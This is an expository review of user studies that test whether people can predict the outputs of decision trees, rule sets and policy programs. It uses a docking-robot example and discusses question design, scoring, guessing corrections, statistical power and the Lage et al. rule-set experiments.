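# Can people predict what a decision tree, rule set or policy program will do? User studies of forward simulation

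## What it means to predict a model's output by reading it

Some machine-learning models, typically decision trees, sets of if-then rules and small programs, are short enough to print on a page. Researchers often call them interpretable because a person can follow them by hand. Forward simulation tests that claim by giving a person a model and an input and asking them to follow the model's steps and write down the output. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2011 to 2019, and most used models that give one answer about one case. Models of the same form now also control simulated robots and game characters, where they choose many actions in a row.

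### A docking robot

A small robot might measure its battery level, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and whether its left side is clear. This decision tree uses those readings to pick the robot's next move.

```
Is the battery at most 20%?
  yes: dock
  no:  Is the nearest obstacle more than 0.5 m away?
         yes: go forward
         no:  Is the left side clear?
                yes: turn left
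                no:  turn right
```

A decision tree is a model that reaches an output through a series of questions about the input, where each answer determines the next question. The end points that hold the outputs are called leaves, and this tree has four. Its depth, the number of questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf, is three.

Suppose the battery is at 64%, the nearest obstacle is 0.3 m away, and something blocks the left side. The battery is above 20%, so the reader takes the "no" branch. The obstacle is closer than 0.5 m, so the answer is "no" again. The left side is not clear, so the robot turns right. The reader made three comparisons and did no arithmetic. With the battery at 15%, the reader would have stopped after the first question.

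The tree is also a policy, meaning a rule or program that chooses an action from the current state at every time step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, a policy is a function π from a set of states S to a set of actions A. The robot's action affects its next state, which becomes the tree's next input, whereas a model that sorts patients into diagnoses has no such loop.

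### The same logic as rules and as code

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that applies decides.

1. If the battery is at most 20%, dock.
2. Otherwise, if the nearest obstacle is more than 0.5 m away, go forward.
3. Otherwise, if the left side is clear, turn left.
4. Otherwise, turn right.

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced this form and pointed out that a condition that holds always leads to an output, never to another question. The docking tree already has that shape, so it can be copied directly into a list. Most trees also contain questions where both answers lead to further questions. If a robot with a low battery first had to check whether the dock was free, the first rule would need two conditions joined by "and". The general method is to write a rule for each leaf that includes every answer on the path to it. Rivest used this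 method to show that lists can express whatever trees can.

Applied to all four leaves, that recipe gives a decision set, also called a rule set: an unordered collection of independent if-then rules.

- If the battery is at most 20%, dock.
- If the battery is above 20% and the nearest obstacle is more than 0.5 m away, go forward.
- If the battery is above 20%, the nearest obstacle is at most 0.5 m away and the left side is clear, turn left.
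- If the battery is above 20%, the nearest obstacle is at most 0.5 m away and the left side is not clear, turn right.

A rule's terms are its individual conditions and output items. (Rivest used the word for a whole string of conditions joined by "and".) The list above uses three conditions, while the set needs nine because each of its rules must be true on its own. Rule 3 of the list holds only for a charged robot with something in front of it, but the rule doesn't state this, so a reader has to infer it from the two rules above. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made this hidden dependence their main argument against lists, since each further rule applies only to the cases left over by the earlier ones.

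Rule sets are harder to read in one respect, because an input may satisfy no rule or several. In the formal definition that Lakkaraju and colleagues gave, if an input satisfies exactly one rule, that rule supplies the output. If it satisfies none, the model uses a default, and if it satisfies several, a tie-breaking function decides. The four docking rules exclude one another and cover every case, so they need neither a default nor a tie-breaker. But if the second rule lacked the condition "the battery is above 20%", a robot at 15% on an open floor would satisfy both "dock" and "go forward". A reader of such a set has to keep checking after finding one matching rule. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the default or the tie-breaker determined the output in 14% to 22% of cases.

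Finally, the policy as a short program:

```
def choose_action(battery, obstacle, left_clear):
    if battery <= 20:
        return "dock"
    if obstacle > 0.5:
        return "go forward"
    if left_clear:
        return "turn left"
    return "turn right"
```

Written this way, the program is the rule list in another notation. Unlike plain trees, programs can also contain loops and values that persist from one step to the next, but current methods produce many programs that use neither. *DiPRL* (2026) presents a method for learning policies as programs built only from if-else statements, and acknowledges that for a task needing loops, the method could produce a readable but inferior program.

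*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy program for the Atari game Seaquest that resembles the docking robot example. The player steers a submarine that must rescue divers, fight off enemies and come up for air. Under the program, the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are aboard. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it goes for a diver if one is available and fights if not. Each output names a skill that a neural network carries out, so someone who correctly predicts "surface" still cannot say which way the joystick will move.

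All four versions of the docking policy return the same action in every possible state. If readers are slower or less accurate with one version than with another, the difference must therefore come from how the versions set out the logic.

### Simulatability and its two senses

Simulatability is the usual name for the degree to which a person can reproduce a model's computation in reasonable time. It goes back to Lipton (2016), who suggested in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, and argued only that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude is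 the difference between one minute and almost seventeen hours.

Under this definition, no type of model is inherently simulatable, though the word "interpretable" tends to hide this. Lipton made the point about trees, rule systems and linear models, and thought an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) illustrated the effect of size by contrasting a decision set of 5 rules with one of 5,000.

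A reader can also simulate a model without understanding it. Lipton treated simulatability separately from decomposability, the property that each part of a model has an intuitive meaning. If the docking tree tested "sensor 17" and "sensor 4" instead of the battery and the obstacle, a reader could trace it just as well but would not know why the robot turned.

Lipton suggested that simulatability may divide into two kinds, depending on whether size refers to the whole model or to the computation behind a single output. In trees, the gap between these two sizes grows quickly. A tree of yes-or-no questions with L leaves contains L − 1 questions, but if it is perfectly balanced, any one input passes through only log₂ L of them. With 1,024 leaves, that is ten questions out of 1,023. Anyone could work through those ten in a minute or two using a diagram, though nobody could keep the whole tree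 in mind.

Trees of this size do occur. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural-network controllers into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, meaning that they trained these simpler, more readable models to imitate the networks' decisions. They then pruned the trees, arguing that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, and that an explicit form doesn't guarantee this. On one task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the full tree earned about 90% of the original network's reward and a version with 32 leaves earned about 78%. Pruning cut the number of questions in the whole tree from 1,023 to 31, but if both trees were balanced, the number needed to predict a single action fell only from ten to five. Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability by the number of leaves, which reflects how much shorter the whole tree became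 but overstates how much easier it became to predict a single action.

A measure that Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed fits the second sense better. They averaged the number of questions that each input in a reference collection meets on its way to a leaf:

average path length = (1/N) · Σ L(xₙ)

where N is the number of inputs and L(xₙ) is the number of questions on the path of input n. Their reason for not counting all the questions in the tree was that such a count might penalise a tree that handles most cases briefly and needs involved logic only for a few outliers. Imagine 100 moments in the docking robot's day: 10 with a low battery, 70 on open floor, 20 near an obstacle. The average is (10 × 1 + 70 × 2 + 20 × 3) / 100, or 2.1 questions. In a cluttered room, with 20 moments on open floor and 70 near an obstacle, the same tree averages 2.6. So the figure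 describes a tree together with the situations it meets, and for a policy those situations depend partly on the actions it has already chosen.

Lipton discussed only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) applied both senses to reinforcement learning policies. They rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step Python, then used computing time per action as a proxy for the effort of working out one output, and file size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. On simple control tasks, trees took less time per action than small neural networks, but a network could have a smaller file than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A claim that one policy is "more interpretable" than another is therefore incomplete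 unless it specifies whether it means working out one output or reading the whole program.

Neither measure involves a reader, and a count of steps can be misleading about human effort. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that choose among rules of thumb for ordering jobs, and counts it as an advantage that users can trace the branch by stepping through a few conditions. However, one of those conditions tests whether a weighted sum of five quantities, with coefficients such as 0.79 and −1.84, is greater than zero. That counts as one check, but a person has to do five multiplications and add the results, which is much more work than comparing a battery level with 20%.

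### Evaluation with people and without them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluation into three types, which helps show where forward simulation belongs. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, a technician uses the tree to decide whether the docking robot may run unattended in a hospital corridor. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part and the experimenter can control the difficulty of the material. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a formal proxy, such as the number of leaves.

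Doshi-Velez and Kim listed forward simulation as a human-grounded method. The participant sees an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and must give the model's output, even if that output is wrong. For example, if a robot's sensor misses a glass door and the model outputs "go forward", the correct answer is "go forward", and a participant who writes "turn left" to avoid the door has made an error.

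They listed counterfactual simulation alongside forward simulation. In this task, the participant also sees the output and has to say what must change for the model to produce a different one. In the case traced earlier, where the robot turned right, moving the obstacle beyond 0.5 m would make the robot go forward. More commonly, the participant is given the change and has to predict the result. For example, would the robot still turn right if its battery fell to 15%? (No, it would dock.) Studies also use verification questions, in which the participant judges whether a proposed output or statement agrees with the model.

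Doshi-Velez and Kim held that measures used in place of studies with people, such as sparsity or tree size, are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the measure. Few such experiments exist for policies, although many interpretable policies have been proposed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on them, with decision trees the most common form. In 2026, *DiPRL* and *Scheduling That Speaks* both left studies with people to future work, and Ringer and Tokic wrote that such studies remain necessary.

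Emunds and colleagues also postpone their user study and rely on counts instead. Their Seaquest program has 4 rules and needs 3 checks per decision, compared with 16 rules and an average of 23.56 checks for an earlier rule-based policy. They call this well within the limits of human working memory, usually put at about seven items. The drop is large and very probably helps. But the earlier policy chose the submarine's actual moves, whereas theirs chooses a skill, so the two sets of rules make different kinds of decisions. The memory limit is also an odd measure, since it concerns what a person can hold in mind at once, and someone with the program in front of them can forget each check once it is done.

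Two questions therefore need evidence from readers. The first is which structural features of a tree, rule set or program measurably slow people down or lead them into errors. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues found in 2016 that question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a particular question, mattered most, more than total size. The second is whether such findings, which come mainly from models that decide once, hold for policies that act repeatedly. Kohler and colleagues note that an operator may have to read a policy many times before an episode ends. Even for the docking robot, predicting its position after twenty moves takes up to sixty comparisons, and the reader must also picture how the room looks after each turn, which the tree does not show.

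## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

Researchers testing whether people can read a tree have to decide what to ask, how to present it and what to count as success, and these decisions can change the result. For example, if they record only right and wrong answers, a feature that slows every reader down can look harmless.

### Five questions about one tree

Suppose the docking robot's battery is at 50%, the nearest obstacle is 0.4 m away and the left side is clear, so the tree outputs "turn left". Suppose also that the printed tree shows how many of 100 recorded moments ended at each leaf: 10 at "dock", 70 at "go forward", 15 at "turn left" and 5 at "turn right". Only the last of these five questions uses the counts.

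| Type | Question | Answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What does the robot do? | It turns left. | 3 |
| Verify a proposed output | Is "turn left" the tree's output? | Yes. | 3, plus a check against the proposed action |
| Judge a changed input | The robot turns left. Would it do something else if the obstacle were 0.8 m away? | Yes, it would go forward. | 2, plus a check against the original action |
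| Say which inputs would have to change | For the robot to go forward, which readings must change, which must stay as they are, and which don't matter? | The obstacle must be farther away, the battery must stay above 20%, and the left side doesn't matter. | 2 |
| Find an unusual case | Among the moments when the robot turned, which reading was unusual? | A blocked left side. | 1, between 15 and 5 |

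The counts assume that the reader starts at the top of the tree, but a quick reader may check less. If the proposed action were "dock", the reader could reject it by checking only the battery.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted all of the computer's operations, not only comparisons. At each test in a tree, the computer fetches a reading, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. They recorded 17 operations for an input that ended at depth 5 and 32 for one that ended at depth 10. Both figures fit the formula 3d + 2, where d is the leaf's depth, so the prediction question above would take 11 operations. For predictions from a tree, counting operations ranks questions in the same order as counting comparisons, but it also covers models that do arithmetic.

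Neither count includes searching. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked about trees that sorted animals into classes such as bird and reptile. For their unusual-case questions, they built trees in which most birds reached one leaf and the flightless ones another. Participants got 73% of these questions right, against 98% for plain prediction, although the docking version takes only one comparison. This is probably because readers have no input to follow and have to search the leaves for the relevant ones.

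Counterfactual questions vary a lot between studies. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, told participants the model's original output before changing the input, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task the same way. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, proposed an output and asked whether the change in input would affect its correctness. Answering this requires working out the original case too, which in the docking example takes five comparisons instead of two. Participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues first worked out the original output themselves, then gave the new one. Differences between studies in how hard people find counterfactual questions may therefore come from the wording.

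The answer form can also affect the results. When Piltaver and colleagues asked which inputs would have to change, participants had to click once for each question on the path, while the other tasks took a single click. Clicking therefore accounted for some of the extra time on that task.

### What participants see, and in what order

Participants answer the five questions with the tree on the screen, which suits forward simulation when it means following a model's own steps. Researchers who study explanations of neural networks use the term more loosely, for predicting an output from an input and an explanation. In those studies, a visible explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, includes the predicted output in its explanation. They therefore had participants study 16 explained examples and then predict outputs for new inputs without looking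 back at the examples. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. Hiding the docking tree would have the same drawback, since a wrong answer could come from misreading the tree or from forgetting it. But it would test whether people can predict what the robot will do without a printout, as someone who meets it in a corridor would have to.

The choice of subject matter also involves a trade-off. Most people would expect a robot with a flat battery to dock, so they could get that question right without reading the model. Lage and colleagues prevented this by inventing aliens with food preferences and illnesses, and used a new alien for each question so that nobody could generalise from the last one. Slack and colleagues used synthetic data with letters as input names. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, which sets out the design of the animal survey, Piltaver,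 Luštrek and colleagues (2014) argued for a subject that everyone knows about equally well and finds interesting enough to keep going. The risk is that a participant reads "feathers: yes" and answers "bird" without looking at the tree.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used models trained on real data and asked participants to ignore what they already knew, an instruction that is easy to give but impossible to enforce. Hase and Bansal guarded against prior knowledge better by choosing inputs on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so a participant who ignored the model and gave the true answer would score only 50%.

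Reading speed differs greatly from person to person. If everyone answers questions about every version of a model, these differences largely cancel out because each person is compared with themselves. Piltaver and colleagues chose this design because they had few participants (52 finished the survey). They kept the survey under 100 questions so that people would not tire or lose interest.

When seeing one version would affect how people respond to the next, a study can show each person only one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, with highlighting to show which part of the curve the AI had used. Each of four groups saw highlighting with a different level of accuracy. If participants had seen more than one level, someone who learned the AI's rule from accurate highlighting could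 have kept applying it when the highlighting was poor. Many studies show each participant every version of one feature but only one version of another. In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, each participant saw every level of one kind of complexity, but only in recipes or only in medicine.

Practice questions help show whether people are struggling with the tree or with the task itself. Piltaver and colleagues gave a worked example before each task, then a test question that participants had to get right before continuing. Online studies also need to filter out people who click through the questions just to get paid. Slack and colleagues included a simple addition problem and asked at the end whether participants had really tried, promising payment either way, and 930 out of 1,000 passed both checks. Lage and colleagues were stricter and lost more than half of their recruits. Strict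 screening gives cleaner data, but the results apply to people who could already do the task reasonably well. Screening people before assigning them to versions, as Baer and colleagues did, is also safer, because if the harder version loses more people after assignment, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

The order of questions matters because people speed up with practice and slow down when they tire. Piltaver and colleagues used a Latin square, in which each question appears equally often in every position. With three questions, one participant gets the order ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. They kept the types of question in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest. Order is therefore more likely to distort comparisons between types of question than comparisons between trees, because people reached the later types with more practice.

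### Accuracy, time and rated difficulty

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the model's output. Response time needs more care to measure because it depends on when the clock starts and stops. Piltaver and colleagues hid each question until the participant clicked a start button, and stopped the clock before asking how difficult the question had been. They reported medians because response times have no upper limit and a single interruption can distort an average. Lage and colleagues subtracted each participant's average from their times so that consistently slow readers would not skew the comparison.

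They also reported times only for correct answers. This is common, and it excludes wrong answers from people who quickly gave up and guessed, but it can hide a slowdown. Suppose ten people each take 20 seconds to read a short tree, and all get it right. With a longer tree, six take 25 seconds and get it right, while the other four take 60 seconds and get it wrong. The average for correct answers rises by 5 seconds, but the average for everyone rises by 19. The problem grows as errors become more common, so it is worst for the hardest material. Reporting both averages would reveal it.

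Ratings are easy to collect but harder to interpret. Difficulty ratings rose with response time in the work of Piltaver and colleagues. Lage and colleagues found much the same, but noted that their participants earned more per hour on questions they could finish quickly. Ratings are a poorer guide to whether people are right. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants did better with explanations they had rated more highly. In the 2026 study by Baer and colleagues, ratings tracked accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct, and people with misleading explanations apparently could not tell how badly they were doing.

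People can also trade speed and accuracy against each other. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this as nearly universal, from insects to primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* (2020) points out that neither measure is therefore enough on its own to judge ability. People usually take longer when an experimenter stresses accuracy and make more mistakes when the experimenter stresses speed (*The samplr package*, 2026).

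Telling people to put accuracy first can change both how fast they read a tree and how often they get it wrong. Suppose a reader takes 2 seconds per comparison and makes a mistake on 2% of them, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. If the same reader, told to put accuracy first, rechecks every comparison and catches nine mistakes out of ten, the time per comparison doubles to 4 seconds and the error rate per comparison falls to 0.2%.

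| | 3 comparisons | 10 comparisons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, accuracy | 94.1% | 81.7% | 12.4 points |
| Single pass, time | 6 s | 20 s | 14 s |
| Double-checking, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.4 points |
| Double-checking, time | 12 s | 40 s | 28 s |

The chance of error at each step of the longer path is the same as before, but the difference in accuracy has almost vanished and the difference in time has doubled. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and thought this was why their rule sets affected time and not accuracy. In their pilot studies, time pressure had made people much less accurate. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) similarly used tasks meant to test efficiency, and its registered hypotheses predicted no substantial differences in accuracy.

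Psychologists sometimes merge accuracy and time into one score. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* describes one such measure, the balanced integration score, which puts accuracy and time on a common scale and subtracts time from accuracy. According to *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (2018), a merged score is useful only when a factor improves both speed and accuracy or worsens both. If one layout made people faster but less accurate, the two effects could cancel out and the layout would seem to make no difference. For most comparisons of readable models, reporting accuracy and time separately is more informative.

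### Allowing for guesses

Someone who picks at random among the docking robot's four actions will be right a quarter of the time. With a yes-or-no question, the same person will be right half the time. To compare the two scores, an experimenter can estimate how many answers came from something better than chance. Suppose a share s of the answers come from correct tracing and the rest are random guesses among k equally likely outputs. Then

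accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives the correction for guessing:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% into 60% when there are four possible outputs and 40% when there are two. When participants answer every question, the correction is equivalent to an old rule for marking school tests, R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per question (Frary, 1988, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). The correction cannot change which of two trees did better if both have the same number of outputs and nobody skips a question. It matters when a study compares prediction questions with four possible answers to verification questions with two.

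Frary considers "correction" a severe misnomer, because the resulting scores are not a reasonable estimate of what people would have scored without guessing. The formula also simplistically assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random among all the choices. Tree readers often do neither. One who sees that the battery is above 20% and then gives up can rule out "dock" and guess among the other three actions. Another may follow the tree to the last question, misread it and turn right instead of left. That reader wasn't guessing and had no chance of a lucky hit. If all the errors in the docking study were slips of this kind, the raw score of 70% would be right and the corrected 60% would be too low. But in a large tree with only two outputs, a slip can easily lead to another leaf with the same output, so some correct answers come from faulty tracing. It is best to report both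 the raw and the corrected score.

The correction also works only if the outputs are equally common. In the 100 recorded moments, the robot went forward 70 times. If the experimenter draws test cases at random from that record, a participant who has never seen the tree can score about 70% by always answering "go forward". The baseline should then be the share of the most common output. With 70% in place of 1/k, a score of 85% becomes (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 50%, whereas a baseline of 1/4 would give 80%. The problem is worse for policies that repeat one action for many steps, because participants can answer "the same as last time" and usually be right.

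Studies usually choose test cases so that each output appears equally often. Slack and colleagues, who used pairs of original and changed inputs, also balanced how often the output changed. Half of the original outputs were "yes", half of the new outputs were "yes", and the output changed in half of the pairs, so tossing a coin or always answering "no change" would score 50%. But balancing makes rare situations common in the test, so the average score no longer measures how often an operator will predict the robot correctly on an ordinary day.

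A study also needs a rule for scoring skipped questions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* told participants to answer "Skip" if they were stuck after about two minutes. This discourages guessing, but if the score leaves out skipped questions, a tree that people often give up on can still score highly. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question, partly to avoid favouring explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

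### How many answers a comparison needs

A study can also fail to find a difference because it is too small. For two conditions with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of answers needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect a difference in either direction and has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 290 answers per condition, and distinguishing 97% from 94% takes about 745. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (2018) gives about 293 and 748. The second comparison needs more answers because its difference is less than a third as large and the formula squares it, which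 outweighs the lower variance of scores near 100%. In the double-checking example, telling readers to be careful would raise the number of answers needed from about 105 to more than 1,000.

These figures are for independent answers, but 20 answers from one person are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the task will get many of them wrong. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people in each group and 20 test answers from each person, or 1,000 answers per group. Allowing for differences between people, they calculated that a one-sided test would have 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points. With 1,000 independent answers per group at around 70% accuracy, the same test could have detected a difference of about 5 points. Having the same people answer in both conditions recovers some of the lost power.

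Gan (2025) stresses in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that when a result is not statistically significant, there may be no effect or the study may have missed it. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is more informative. Hase and Bansal tested Anchor, which explains a model's output with short rules. On tables of personal data, it raised people's accuracy by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6 either way. Anchor might have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it considerably, so the result is weak evidence of whether it helps.

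Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 answers, would matter, and tested whether their data could rule out a drop that large. When the accuracy of the highlighting fell from 70% to 55%, participants' scores fell by 1.9 points, and the data ruled out a 10-point drop. When it fell from 100% to 85%, scores fell by 6.6 points, but the interval ran from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so a 10-point drop was still possible. An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference in either case, but only the first result is evidence that the change made little difference.

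Most of the older experiments on trees and rule sets did not include a test like this, and many had accuracy close to the maximum. Piltaver and colleagues found that participants answered 97.6% of plain prediction questions correctly, so even a perfect redesign of the trees could raise the average by only 2.4 points. When accuracy is this high, a null result on accuracy is weak evidence that a feature is harmless, and differences in response time are usually more informative.

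## Which features of a rule set slow readers down

The most detailed evidence on rule sets comes from six experiments that Lage and colleagues ran in 2018 and published in 2019. They varied the length of a decision set, the number of intermediate concepts in it and how often its terms were repeated, and measured how long people took to answer questions about it. Decision sets have no tree depth, so the experiments did not test it.

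### Meals and medicines for aliens

Participants read rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly learned about an alien. In the recipe version, the inputs were settings such as "weekend" or "laughing" and the outputs were groups of food. In the clinical version, the inputs were symptoms and the outputs were classes of drug. The rules had the same logic in both versions, but Lage and colleagues wanted the clinical one to feel riskier, since a wrong prescription could be fatal and a wrong meal would only be unpleasant. An on-screen dictionary listed the members of each group. Each drug's name began with the first letter of its class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics), so that drugs would be about as easy to look up as foods.

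Every question gave three observations about an alien, and readers needed all three to answer. Prediction questions asked for a meal or treatment that would suit the alien, and any combination that fitted the rules counted as correct. Verification questions proposed two items and asked whether they would suit the alien. Counterfactual questions also proposed two items, but then replaced one observation, for example "hoarse" with "anxious", and asked whether the verdict would change.

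Two of the experiments, one in each domain, varied the size of the rule sets, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because readers could skim conditions for relevant words but had to read an output in full. According to their technical report, each observation appeared three times regardless of the number of lines, so a longer set gave readers more text to skim but no more matches to check.

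Two more experiments dealt with cognitive chunks, which are intermediate concepts built from several input conditions. A chunk is explicit if the rule set defines it once and gives it a name, and implicit if the conditions are written out wherever they are needed. An earlier round of experiments by the same group, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, includes an example that can be shortened to this:

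```
Explicit:  checking the news or coughing → windy
           weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Implicit:  weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains
```

If it is the weekend and the alien is coughing, a reader of the explicit version has to find the line that says "coughing" means "windy", and then look for a rule about windy weekends. A reader of the implicit version needs only one line. The 2019 rule sets had 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either explicit or implicit, and four lines plus one for each explicit chunk.

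In the last two experiments, the observed terms appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a set of six lines. Lage and colleagues expected repetition to slow people down because each extra appearance adds a line that might be the relevant one.

Each combination of levels appeared once with each type of question, which made 18 questions for size and 18 for chunks. Repetition had four levels and three question types, which makes 12 questions, the number in the technical report, but the conference paper gives 15. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the screening, with 52 to 70 in each experiment.

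### The cost of each feature

Lage and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the response times in each experiment. For size in the clinical version, it amounts to

time = constant + 1.17 × lines + 2.35 × output terms + 10.5 (if verification) + 21.0 (if counterfactual)

where time is in seconds, relative to the participant's own average, and only correct answers count. The table gives the coefficients for the features of the rule sets. The 95% intervals in brackets follow from the published p-values.

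| Feature | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra line | 1.2 s (0.6 to 1.7) | 1.0 s (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Each extra term in the outputs | 2.4 s (1.2 to 3.5) | 1.6 s (0.1 to 3.1) |
| Each extra chunk | 6.0 s (4.2 to 7.9) | 5.9 s (4.5 to 7.3) |
| Explicit instead of implicit chunks | 13.0 s (7.0 to 19.0) | 7.9 s (3.5 to 12.4) |
| Each extra repetition | 1.9 s (−1.3 to 5.1) | 0.9 s (−1.5 to 3.2) |

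Going from 2 lines to 10 adds a predicted 9.4 seconds in the clinical version and 8.1 in the recipe version. Going from 1 chunk to 5 adds 24.2 and 23.5 seconds. That is a large increase for questions that took roughly a minute or less each, judging by the average session length of about 19 minutes, including the tutorial and practice.

The regressions assume that an extra line adds the same amount of time whatever the question, so each coefficient is an average over prediction, verification and counterfactual questions. Lage and colleagues report that the trends looked similar for all three, but the coefficients don't measure how much an extra line slows someone who only has to predict the output, as in forward simulation.

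The result for repetition is unclear rather than negative, because the clinical interval reaches 5.1 seconds per repetition, which is close to the estimated time that each chunk adds.

None of the features had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The number of output terms came closest. Accuracy fell in both domains as the number of terms rose (p = 0.011 and 0.077), but neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. If readers got 90% of questions right with two output terms, the coefficients imply they would get about 86% right with five, a drop that would matter to anyone relying on the answers.

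Eight extra lines raised rated difficulty by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Four extra chunks raised it by 0.7 points in the clinical version and 1.0 in the recipe version.

The type of question often affected response time more than the rules did. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, depending on the experiment, and verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer. In the clinical version, someone answering a counterfactual question about the largest rule set would need about 37 seconds more than someone making a prediction from the smallest, and 21 of those seconds come from the type of question. In a workshop paper on the recipe experiments, Lage and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra checking step. Practice may also explain part of the extra time on verification questions, because the questions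 always came in the order verification, prediction, counterfactual. It can't explain the extra time on counterfactual questions, which came last and would have benefited most from practice.

People also made more errors on counterfactual questions than on prediction questions. The coefficients imply that people who got 90% of prediction questions right would get between 62% and 86% of counterfactual questions right, depending on the experiment. Every drop was statistically significant except the smallest, which was in the clinical version of the chunks experiment. The real gap is probably wider, because a guess is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no counterfactual question than on a prediction question with a list of items to tick.

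### A mix-up between the two domains

The conference paper and the technical report are both inconsistent about the effect of size. According to the text, the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but the coefficient tables show the reverse.

Lage and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. They had 66 tests (11 coefficients × three outcome measures × two domains), so a p-value had to be below about 0.00076. In their technical report, the clinical results meet this threshold, with p-values of 0.000014 for lines and 0.000074 for output terms, but the recipe results do not, with p-values of 0.0032 and 0.038.

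The same reversal occurs in three other places. According to the prose, counterfactual questions in the chunk experiment were not significantly slower in the recipe domain, but the non-significant result is in the clinical column. In the size experiment, the prose describes the effects of verification questions as inconclusive in the clinical domain, but the inconclusive figures are under recipe. The prose also says that people rated implicit chunks as easier only in the recipe domain, where the p-value is 0.017, but the clinical p-value is 0.00004.

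The workshop paper shows that the column headings are right and the prose swapped the two domains. In that paper, Lage and colleagues covered only the recipe experiments, and they printed the same numbers that appear in the later recipe column.

The correction changes little about what to expect from readers. An extra line slowed readers by 1.17 seconds in one domain and 1.01 in the other, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. These estimates therefore don't show that length matters only for prescriptions or only for recipes.

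### The earlier round in 2018

Narayanan and colleagues had already run six similar experiments in the same two domains, using only verification questions. They recruited 600 people and analysed responses from 452. This table compares the predicted extra time, in seconds, for the same changes in both rounds, with the clinical figure before the recipe figure.

| Change | 2018, verification only | 2019, three question types |
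|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | 26.4 / 30.2 | 9.4 / 8.1 |
| From 2 to 5 output terms | 5.0 / 4.0 | 7.1 / 4.7 |
| From 1 to 5 chunks | 18.4 / 33.8 | 24.2 / 23.5 |
| From 2 to 5 repetitions | 6.4 / 7.2 | 5.7 / 2.7 |
| From implicit to explicit chunks | 11.8 / 15.3 | 13.0 / 7.9 |

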